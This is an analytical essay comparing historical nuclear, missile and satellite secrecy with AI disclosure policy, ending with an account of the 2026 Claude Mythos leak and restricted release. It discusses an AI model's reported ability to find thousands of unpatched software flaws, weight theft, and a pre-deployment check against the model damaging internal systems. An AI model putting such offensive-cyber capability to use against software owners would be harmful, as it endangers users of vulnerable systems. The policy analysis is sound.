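Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviets. OSTI estimates at least 12–18 months, while Holloway estimates two to three years. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the Soviets saved any time, because they checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that the data removed a lot of uncertainty. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, had almost the same design as the one the Americans had tested in July 1945.

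However, the stolen information did not lead Stalin to race for a bomb during the war. As late as May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin turned the project into a crash programme only after the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people. The end of the war had freed some of these resources, but the timing suggests that public proof that the bomb worked had far more effect on Stalin than secret reports.

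### A proposed demonstration and a remark at Potsdam

In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, proposed revealing the bomb by demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, rather than by using it on a city. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics. It also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust any American proposal for international control. A demonstration would have shown Moscow that the bomb worked, just as Hiroshima did, so the proposal's advantage was in preserving trust rather than secrecy.

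OSTI's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb* sets out the objections to demonstrating the bomb first. If the Americans announced a demonstration in advance, the Japanese might try to intercept the bomber or move prisoners of war to the site. Nobody had tested the uranium bomb, and if it failed to explode, Japan would have the wreckage. Few planners thought a demonstration would end the war quickly.

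On 24 July, at the Allied conference in Potsdam, President Truman walked over to Stalin and mentioned a new weapon. The US State Department's *Editor's Note* on the conversation collects four recollections, because no official record has been found. Truman remembered describing a weapon "of unusual destructive force". His secretary of state, James Byrnes, recalled Truman saying he had told Stalin that it was a bomb and that the United States would soon use it on Japan. Truman does not call it atomic in any of the four accounts. Stalin replied that he hoped the Americans would use it well.

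The Americans and the British misread Stalin's calm. Soviet intelligence had been following the project since autumn 1941, so Truman had told Stalin almost nothing new. Truman still didn't know how much Stalin had already learned. According to Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, the president came away thinking that Stalin hadn't understood what he was being told. Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin seemed delighted.

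### The Smyth Report

Within days of bombing Nagasaki on 9 August, the US government published an official history of the bomb's development, which the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had started work on in 1944. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, identifies two motives for publishing it. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, thought citizens needed the basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves wanted to limit what the some 500,000 people who had worked on the project would say. They could discuss anything in the report, but risked prosecution under the Espionage Act if they went beyond it. Some officials objected that the report would help the Soviet Union, and the British were reluctant, but Truman personally approved its release.

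Groves, Smyth and a scientific adviser drew up the first declassification rules for nuclear weapons to decide what could go in the Smyth Report. A fact had to be already known, fairly obvious or of no real use in making a bomb. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows that they allowed the basic nuclear physics but cut implosion, the method of using explosives to compress plutonium, along with the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The Hanford plant in Washington state, which produced the plutonium, took a fifth of the project's resources but got two paragraphs. Groves also wanted the report to name more people, because scientists who felt overlooked might give away secrets while claiming credit.

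Groves was willing to reveal general facts, such as which methods of making bomb fuel had worked, because he expected newspapers to find them out anyway. His critics thought these facts were exactly what a rival needed, since anyone who started with the right methods would work out the details. Gordin judges that in the late 1940s the critics were "more right than wrong". The Soviets published a translation of the Smyth Report in early 1946, with a print run that Gordin puts at 30,000 copies. They used it as a general guide to separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new engineers. Stalin had decided to follow the American route as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable.

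*Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2016) describes a sentence in the first edition of the Smyth Report about "poisoning", an unexpected problem that nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The Princeton University Press edition, a month later, left the sentence out. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but kept the deleted sentence, so they had evidently compared the two. The deletion may have drawn their attention to a problem they could otherwise have overlooked.

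Smyth defended the decision to publish in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962). He wrote that Hiroshima itself had been "the great disclosure" because it proved that a bomb could be made. He thought his report and the spies had probably mattered little compared with that proof and the basic physics. He added that the Soviets had built a hydrogen bomb very quickly, even though the United States had released no official information about it. This shows that official silence does not guarantee a long monopoly, but his report may still have saved the Soviets time on the earlier atomic bomb. The physicist Hans Bethe, quoted in Secrecy News (2021), thought that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no secrets, but that the hydrogen bomb was "a real secret to protect".

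### Information that is secret from the start

Normally, information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reversed this for nuclear weapons by creating a category called "restricted data", which is secret from the moment it exists unless the government decides that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Restricted Data's *About the blog* reproduces the definition, which begins with "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" and also covers producing bomb fuel and using it to generate power. The Act's wording makes no exception for private citizens who work something out without seeing a government document.

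According to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), the House of Representatives also added FBI investigations of every employee with access to restricted data and raised the penalty for misuse or espionage to life imprisonment or death.

The government could also pressure scientists who had never worked on the bomb. In 1946 a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, curious about the science behind the Smyth Report, submitted a book on fission for publication. According to a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly from the son of one of the physicists, security concerns delayed the book until 1948. The physicists agreed to drop their discussion of implosion, though officials did not formally censor the book.

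### Truman announces the first Soviet test

According to a CIA history of the agency's forecasts, a report of 24 August 1949 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one five days later and did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters, and scientists traced the dust to an atomic explosion.

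On 23 September, Truman announced that the United States had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. He did so partly because officials expected the news to leak. Americans learned from the announcement that their country's nuclear monopoly was over. It also showed Soviet leaders that the United States could detect a test they had concealed, though Truman did not disclose how. If he had kept quiet, they would have been unsure whether anyone had noticed.

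This fits Green and Long's argument about when a state can safely reveal a capability. The Soviets could not easily keep radioactive dust from drifting abroad, so the United States lost little by the announcement. Two days later the Soviet news agency TASS attributed the reports to large-scale blasting for construction work and claimed that the Soviet Union had had the secret of the bomb since 1947. Both governments later developed other ways of watching for tests, including satellites.

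### The Progressive case

In 1979 the "born secret" rule came before a court. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works without relying on stolen documents. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), he interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, one of them by Edward Teller, who helped invent the design.

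The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained restricted data even if Morland had pieced it together from public sources. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that he was restricting the freedom of the press, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter in which another amateur researcher gave similar information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

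No higher court ever ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. The lawsuit also did some of the damage it was meant to prevent. By suing, the government signalled to readers around the world that Morland, an amateur who could easily have made mistakes, had got something important right.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Leading figures in AI often compare their technology to nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for AI governance. The article argues that the comparison leads to misguided policy because AI is a general-purpose technology with a vast range of ordinary uses.

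The comparison is weakest on feasibility. In 1945 the most valuable thing a rival could learn was that a bomb would work, and a single event proved it. AI companies show that a new capability is feasible each time they launch a product with it, usually within months of developing it.

AI development also differs in ownership. The US government paid for the Manhattan Project and decided what its scientists could say, and the president made the final decision on the Smyth Report. With AI, companies make most of these decisions themselves. Congress has not created a "born secret" category for AI, and one would be hard to enforce because thousands of people outside government do similar research.

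The nuclear case may also understate how serious theft would be for AI. The Soviets had the plutonium bomb's design in 1945 but still had to find uranium, build reactors and train engineers. A thief with a model's weights needs only suitable computers. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds a closer parallel in research methods, because a thief who learns a method still needs advanced chips, much as the Soviets needed uranium. It also points out that spies cannot easily pass on an experienced researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

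The comparison is strongest for 1939 and 1940, when competing laboratories that governments did not yet control were doing the fission research. Their leaders disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive, and the French had a commercial reason to publish first. Szilard needed nearly all of them to cooperate, and one refusal was enough to defeat him. An AI company that wants to withhold a dangerous result faces much the same difficulty, because it cannot be sure that its competitors will do the same. Breit succeeded partly because he found a way to protect scientists' credit and partly because the war had changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

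Some later nuclear episodes also have close parallels in AI. The Smyth Report described what the Manhattan Project had achieved but left out the most useful engineering, much as OpenAI did in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima resembles the pursuit in Ding's model. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, argues that AI laboratories must prepare for an all-out effort by foreign intelligence services. Soviet intelligence penetrated Los Alamos, which shows that such an effort can succeed even against a military project.

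Wellerstein regards secrecy and openness as inseparable, because officials who decide what to publish also decide what to hide. He also warns that systems of secrecy tend to perpetuate themselves. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, which discusses his 2021 history *Restricted Data*, argues that nuclear secrecy has done little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and has stifled public debate about them. Congress created the restricted data category in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and the category remains part of American law.

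## Rockets and spy satellites in the Cold War

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Foreigners had only the announcement as evidence. On 4 October the Soviet Union used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and radio amateurs around the world could pick up its signal for themselves.

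Soviet officials publicised the success but hid most details of the programme behind it. They kept the name of the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, out of the press until he died in 1966 and generally announced space launches only after they had worked. At a forum transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the intelligence historian John Prados pointed out that three Soviet moon shots in a row failed before one succeeded in 1959.

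The worst accident happened in October 1960, when a new missile exploded at the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan. Moscow Radio reported that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, had died in an air crash, and the Soviet press never mentioned the explosion. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), describes how American analysts gradually worked out what had happened. They noticed an unusual number of flights into the range, followed by three months without tests, and secret sources later told them of hundreds of dead and injured.

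Sputnik showed that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, but not how many they were building. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged foreigners to assume they were building many. On 5 February 1959 he said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". A CIA paper that June accepted his claim as fact.

### The missile gap

American politicians were already worried that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles than the United States. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) warned of a dangerous period that some generals called the "gap". The main fear was that Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

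US intelligence agencies regularly produced joint forecasts called National Intelligence Estimates. Any agency that disagreed could add a footnote. The table compares three of these forecasts with the number of ICBM launchers that analysts later established the Soviets had. It draws on Parkinson and Potter and on the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), which reprints the last of the three.

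| Date of forecast | Launchers in 1961: main forecast | Launchers in 1961: Air Force | Launchers in mid-1963: main forecast | Launchers in mid-1963: Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | | **91** | |

*MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), a study based on Soviet archives, puts the number of Soviet ICBMs in early 1960 at about a dozen, though this may be a count of missiles rather than launchers. Either way, the number was far below what Washington feared.

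The analysts' biggest mistake was to infer from continued testing that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM widely. The rocket was good for launching satellites but was a poor weapon because it was huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and could not stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. At the JFK Library forum, the historian Timothy Naftali added that Khrushchev chose in late 1959 to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumer goods. He deliberately accepted a period of weakness, so he had a strong reason to hide it.

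Some evidence suggested that the forecasts were too high. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that building the forecast force would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find evidence of them. In early 1960 a working group from several agencies checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam. According to a recollection published by the Defense Department, the group's chairman told Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, about this finding. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not photographed enough of the Soviet Union. In August 1960 Dulles still favoured a forecast of 400 launchers by mid-1963.

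Military budgets also affected the argument. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force would justify them. The Army and Navy gave much lower estimates of Soviet forces, which turned out to be closest to the truth. The journalist Fred Kaplan said at the forum that few officials took these estimates seriously because the two services were competing with the Air Force for money.

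Khrushchev misread the Americans in turn. He knew the missile gap was false, so he looked for a motive behind the American newspaper stories about it. Craig and Radchenko quote him saying that "the journalists write about what the government thinks." But President Eisenhower was trying to play the gap down while Air Force officials leaked their highest estimates to the press. Khrushchev may have had better information available. Prados noted that a Soviet spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, William Whalen, had access to the secret estimates, though this doesn't show how much of them reached Khrushchev.

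### The U-2 and Corona

From 1956 the CIA flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Eisenhower could not use the photographs to answer his critics without revealing the flights, which violated Soviet airspace. The Soviets had tracked the planes on radar from the start and had protested in private, so the secrecy mainly kept the evidence from American voters and most of Congress. It also spared both governments a public confrontation.

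On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The CIA had sent him to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk and Yur'ya in northern Russia. Parkinson and Potter believe the pictures would have cast doubt on the high forecasts of Soviet missile numbers. Instead, the United States lost its best source of evidence. Khrushchev had hoped to make progress on disarmament at a summit in Paris, but it collapsed after Eisenhower refused to apologise.

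The CIA was already developing a replacement for the U-2, a series of satellites called Corona that photographed the Soviet Union on film and dropped the film back to Earth in capsules. The government told the public that these were scientific satellites called Discoverer. After many failures, one returned usable film in August 1960. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered a much larger area. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and by the summer of 1961 analysts had identified two missile complexes.

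In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM programme barely existed. Officials could dismiss one man as a liar or a double agent, but this was harder when satellite photographs supported him.

On 21 September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to 10–25 ICBM launchers. They believed they now had good coverage of more than half the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. The estimate was still too high, but their forecast of 75–125 launchers for mid-1963 proved right. The Air Force still disagreed, and some of its officers kept looking for hidden missiles for years. Kaplan described briefings at which they showed a photograph of a medieval tower in Siberia and suggested that an ICBM might be inside.

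### Gilpatric's speech

News of the correction came out in stages. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told WGBH in an interview that he and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had realised by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara told reporters so at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had just campaigned on a Soviet lead and won. On 25 September, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop published its main finding from a leak, so a careful reader in Moscow could have learned it a month before any official announced it.

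On 21 October Gilpatric made the point officially in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength*, which printed long extracts, reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. Gilpatric said that the US arsenal included 600 heavy bombers and that, even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use by attacking first. He also said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Kremlin boasts, according to Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*.

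This was selective disclosure, since Gilpatric revealed what the government had concluded but didn't mention satellites or say how many missiles it thought the Soviets had. The Soviets had no ready way to shoot down a satellite or hide a missile complex from one, so by Green and Long's reasoning the disclosure was fairly safe. But their test covers only whether the rival can make the capability useless, and Khrushchev could respond in other ways.

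In a 1986 interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*), Gilpatric named two aims. The administration wanted to convince Moscow that it would resist any threat to Berlin, where Khrushchev had been trying to force out Western troops, and it wanted its European allies to build up their non-nuclear forces. Gilpatric travelled to Europe straight after the disclosure and found his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier because he could use the figures in public.

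The speech's effect on the Berlin crisis is harder to establish. Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a German peace treaty on 17 October, four days before the speech. Craig and Radchenko show that he had also decided to resume nuclear testing by early July, so the Soviet test of the largest bomb in history on 30 October is weak evidence of a reply to Gilpatric.

### Whether the speech contributed to the Cuban missile crisis

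In spring 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret. American spy planes discovered them in October, and the two countries came close to war before he agreed to remove them. Historians disagree about how much the Gilpatric speech influenced his decision to send them.

Naftali thinks Khrushchev's whole security policy in 1961 depended on the Americans not finding out how few missiles he had. When Gilpatric showed that they knew, he argues, Khrushchev felt exposed and began putting pressure on the United States around the world to deter it. Naftali cites Soviet records in which Khrushchev told colleagues that the Americans would now use military strength to win concessions, as the Soviets had been doing.

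The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964) supports part of this account. It concludes that by autumn 1961 Moscow had realised that American leaders knew they were ahead and intended to say so publicly. According to a Soviet source whom the CIA considered reliable, Khrushchev resolved by mid-January 1962 to improve the balance before the end of the year. He could not build enough ICBMs in that time, however much he spent, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba. The paper estimates that 40 launchers there would have increased the number of missiles he could fire at the United States by more than half.

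But the same source said that Khrushchev's frustration over Germany was his main reason for wanting to improve the balance. The CIA study also lists his rivalry with China and his wish to protect Cuba. Craig and Radchenko put more weight on prestige. The United States had nuclear missiles in Turkey, on the Soviet border, and Khrushchev resented being told he could not do the same. In a letter to Kennedy in April 1961, six months before the speech, he had already raised the possibility of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Serhii Plokhy, whose history of the crisis The American Scholar reviewed, argues that Khrushchev wanted both to correct the nuclear imbalance and to protect Fidel Castro.

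The letter shows that the speech did not give Khrushchev the idea, but the speech may have made it more attractive by ending the bluff that had made his weakness tolerable. Other American officials kept saying that their country was ahead, so the effect of one speech is difficult to isolate. Khrushchev's earlier exaggerations had also helped create one of his own grievances, the American missiles in Europe. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* notes that the missile-gap myth contributed to the decision to put them there.

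Naftali finds it odd that nobody in the administration suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a secret channel to him. A private message would have warned him without humiliating him. But it would not have reassured the allies or the American public, and Khrushchev could have kept boasting to everyone else. Naftali doesn't consider the public speech reckless, and says nobody can know whether a private approach would have worked better.

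### How spying from space became acceptable

The Soviet Union unintentionally helped American spy satellites by launching Sputnik. It passed over dozens of countries without their permission, and none of them seriously protested. Four days after the launch, Deputy Secretary of Defence Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Soviets had done the United States a good turn by establishing that satellites could fly over foreign territory.

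The Soviet Union at first opposed spying from space, and in 1962 it proposed at the United Nations a ban on using satellites to gather intelligence. It dropped the demand in 1963, by which time it had its own photographic satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union could now watch each other's missile bases, and both had more to lose if they began shooting down each other's satellites.

Two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, turned this tolerance into law. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Under both, each country would check the other without inspectors, using "national technical means of verification", which in practice meant satellites, radars and other remote sensors.

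Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement set the same rules. Each country had to use its technical means of verification in accordance with international law and promised not to interfere with the other's, so neither could blind or destroy a satellite that was checking compliance. Each also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", so a government could not start covering missile silos to stop the other side from counting them. This promise did not require either country to change its existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep the roof.

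The agreements did not mention satellites or define national technical means, so both governments could protect their spy satellites without admitting that they had any. An open admission might have led other countries to object to being photographed, and Soviet leaders would have had to explain to their public why they tolerated American spying.

The negotiators mostly limited what they could count from a distance. Satellites could photograph silos but not missiles in storage, so the Interim Agreement limited launchers. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, partly because satellites could not count them and partly because the United States was ahead in multiple warheads and did not want to give up its lead. Over the following years, both countries added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement.

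President Carter first officially acknowledged the satellites on 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. He was negotiating a second arms agreement and needed Americans to believe that the government could detect Soviet cheating. The government did not acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office, which had run the satellites since 1961, until 18 September 1992. By then, the norm against interfering with the satellites had been in force for twenty years, including six before Carter's speech.

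### What remote observation could show about AI

An ICBM silo is easy to monitor because it is large, cannot move and has only one use. The largest AI data centres share the first two features. Satellites can photograph the buildings as they are built, along with their cooling equipment and electrical substations. Analysts can use these images to estimate how much power a site could draw, and so roughly how much computing it could support.

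Satellite photographs of a data center don't show which chips are inside, and newer chips do far more work with the same electricity. The photographs also don't show how heavily the chips are used, or whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even an accurate figure for computing power would not show what a model can do, since that also depends on the developer's methods and data. American analysts had a similar problem in the mid-1950s, when they used the floor area of Soviet aircraft factories to help estimate bomber production and greatly overestimated it.

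Weapons tests also revealed more than AI tests do. A missile had to fly to be tested, so American radars could track it and receivers could pick up the data it transmitted. A developer can test a model inside an ordinary building without producing a signal that a foreign sensor would detect. AI models are also harder to count than missiles, because each missile needed a launcher, while a developer can copy a model's weights to any site with suitable computers.

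The closest equivalent to a satellite for released models is testing them through an ordinary customer account. This gives more direct evidence of capability than any photograph, but none about internal models. Companies would also find it difficult to accept a promise not to interfere with such testing, because a rival can use large numbers of queries for distillation, and a company might not be able to tell the two apart from the traffic.

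Governments could learn more with the other side's cooperation, for example through meters on a data centre's power supply or chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of their work. Records detailed enough to expose cheating, however, might also expose military uses or trade secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. Spies could provide information that sensors miss, as Penkovsky did. But a spy inside an AI company would also learn methods highly valuable to its competitors, which would test the American position that states may spy for security but not for commercial advantage.

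The United States and China could make a modest agreement based on the 1972 rules. They could promise not to disguise large data centres or interfere with the satellites that monitor them, while letting companies keep ordinary business secrets. Each government could then better estimate the other's computing power but would learn little more about its models, much as the 1972 negotiators could count launchers but not warheads.

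## The leak and partial disclosure of Claude Mythos

Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, its most capable model, on 26 March 2026 and published the official announcement on 7 April, so outsiders can compare the two versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that staff first got an early version for internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems.

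### Two leaks in a week

Anthropic's blog ran on a publishing system that made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Nearly 3,000 unpublished files had built up in a store that anyone could search. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune on 26 March, reported that the files included a draft blog post about Mythos. Two outside security researchers had found the material, and Anthropic closed the store after Fortune told the company about it.

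According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training Mythos, which was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their software, before the arrival of other models that could exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

When Fortune asked about the draft, a spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic was testing a new model with a small group of customers and called it "a step change". The spokesperson mentioned advances in cybersecurity but did not repeat the claim of a long lead over other companies.

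The next day, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described two versions of the draft, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara. Both said the model was "very expensive for us to serve" and that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release.

On 31 March Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, put the leak at around 500,000 lines. Anthropic had uploaded the original code to a public software library when it should have uploaded only the finished version. The company blamed human error and said no customer data had leaked.

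The leak exposed the "harness", the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and limits what it does. It did not include any model's weights. Nolan considered this leak potentially more damaging than the first, because a competitor could study the harness and improve its own product.

### The April announcement

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would give selected organisations Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said that more than 40 other organisations had access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

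Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, did not require it to withhold the model. Outsiders have argued about Anthropic's motives partly because the decision was voluntary.

In a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so they described only a few and acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify.

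For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had the same text on 7 April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. This partly solves Green and Long's problem of proving a capability without giving it away, but readers had to take the claims on trust until Anthropic released the documents.

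The table sorts the disclosures by the four layers of secrecy.

| Layer | Leaked in March | Announced on 7 April | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model's name, and that training was complete | The date when staff first used it | Little of importance |
| Capability | General claims | Benchmark scores and details of a few patched flaws | Details of unpatched flaws |
| How it was made | Code for Claude Code, a separate product | A broad description of the training data | Weights, size and training methods |
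| Use | A plan to start with cyber defenders | 11 partners' names and a rule limiting partners to cybersecurity | Most other users' names and what each partner found |

Anthropic was most secretive about how it made the model. The system card describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. When Anthropic released the next version in June, the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* still listed its size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

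Anthropic revealed a general ability while hiding specific flaws, which is consistent with Green and Long's reasoning, but it hid the flaws only until their owners could repair them. Any government secretly relying on one of those flaws would no longer be able to use it after the repair.

### What the leak changed

Anthropic lost control over the timing of the disclosure because of the leak. Competitors learned about Mythos 12 days before the announcement, and Anthropic had to confirm that the model existed before it was ready to publish test results or name its partners. The leak probably did not delay the defensive work, since many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April.

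The leak also made the claims more believable, because readers expect a company to exaggerate at a product launch and tend to see a document found by accident as more candid. But the leaked document was itself a draft launch announcement, so the difference was smaller than it seemed, and the document is better evidence of what Anthropic planned to say than of what the model could do.

The evidence points to an accident, although a foreign analyst might suspect the company of staging the leak, as Mahnken noted governments sometimes do. The store also held discarded banners, a file about an employee's parental leave and plans for a private retreat, and one draft still had the wrong model name in its subtitle. The second leak gave competitors useful code and embarrassed a company that was about to present itself as a guardian of software security.

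In the leaked draft, Anthropic planned to expand access gradually through its paid interface, but its April announcement ruled out general availability for Mythos Preview. The draft also gave the model's high running cost as a reason for limiting access. Outsiders would not have known this without the leak, because the announcement mentioned only the need for better safeguards.

### How access widened

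On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company did not list the countries. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the countries were friendly to the United States and included France, India and Japan, according to a report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

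A week later, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Existing Mythos users could switch to Claude Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic has used this arrangement for each release since.

| Date in 2026 | Public model | Restricted model | Price per million tokens, input/output |
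|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | $25/$125, after free credits |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | $10/$50 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | $10/$50 for Fable |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | $8/$40 |

On 12 June, soon after that month's release, Anthropic switched off both models to comply with a US export control order, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

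In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three access levels that security teams could apply for, and moved the original Glasswing members into one of them. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical researchers could also apply for access to Mythos.

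The June release let outsiders test much of what they had taken on trust. The research firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its index of general ability, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. But ordinary customers, including any working for foreign intelligence services, still could not test the hacking abilities that had made Mythos famous.

### Why Anthropic announced a model it would not sell

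Anthropic says it made the partial disclosure because warning people leads them to improve their defences. Critics have suggested that it wanted publicity, lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers, or was protecting its prices. All four explanations could be partly true. The June release helps to distinguish between them, because Anthropic then sold the model to everyone but still restricted its hacking abilities.

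#### Warning defenders

Anthropic argued in April that defenders needed a head start because other developers would soon have similar models and might release them less carefully. The leaked draft made the same argument, so the company did not invent it to explain the leak.

Early results show that the head start was useful but repairs were slow. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

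In its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, Anthropic found 6,202 suspected serious flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real, including 1,094 that were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

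These results are stronger evidence for giving defenders the model than for announcing it publicly. The partners could have worked in private, as they had before 7 April. A public warning can reach everyone else, and Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many other organisations to check their own code with models already on sale. It did not say how many, and those organisations were also potential customers. The announcement also alerted competitors, the drawback examined in Ding's model.

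On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Three months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has similar hacking abilities.

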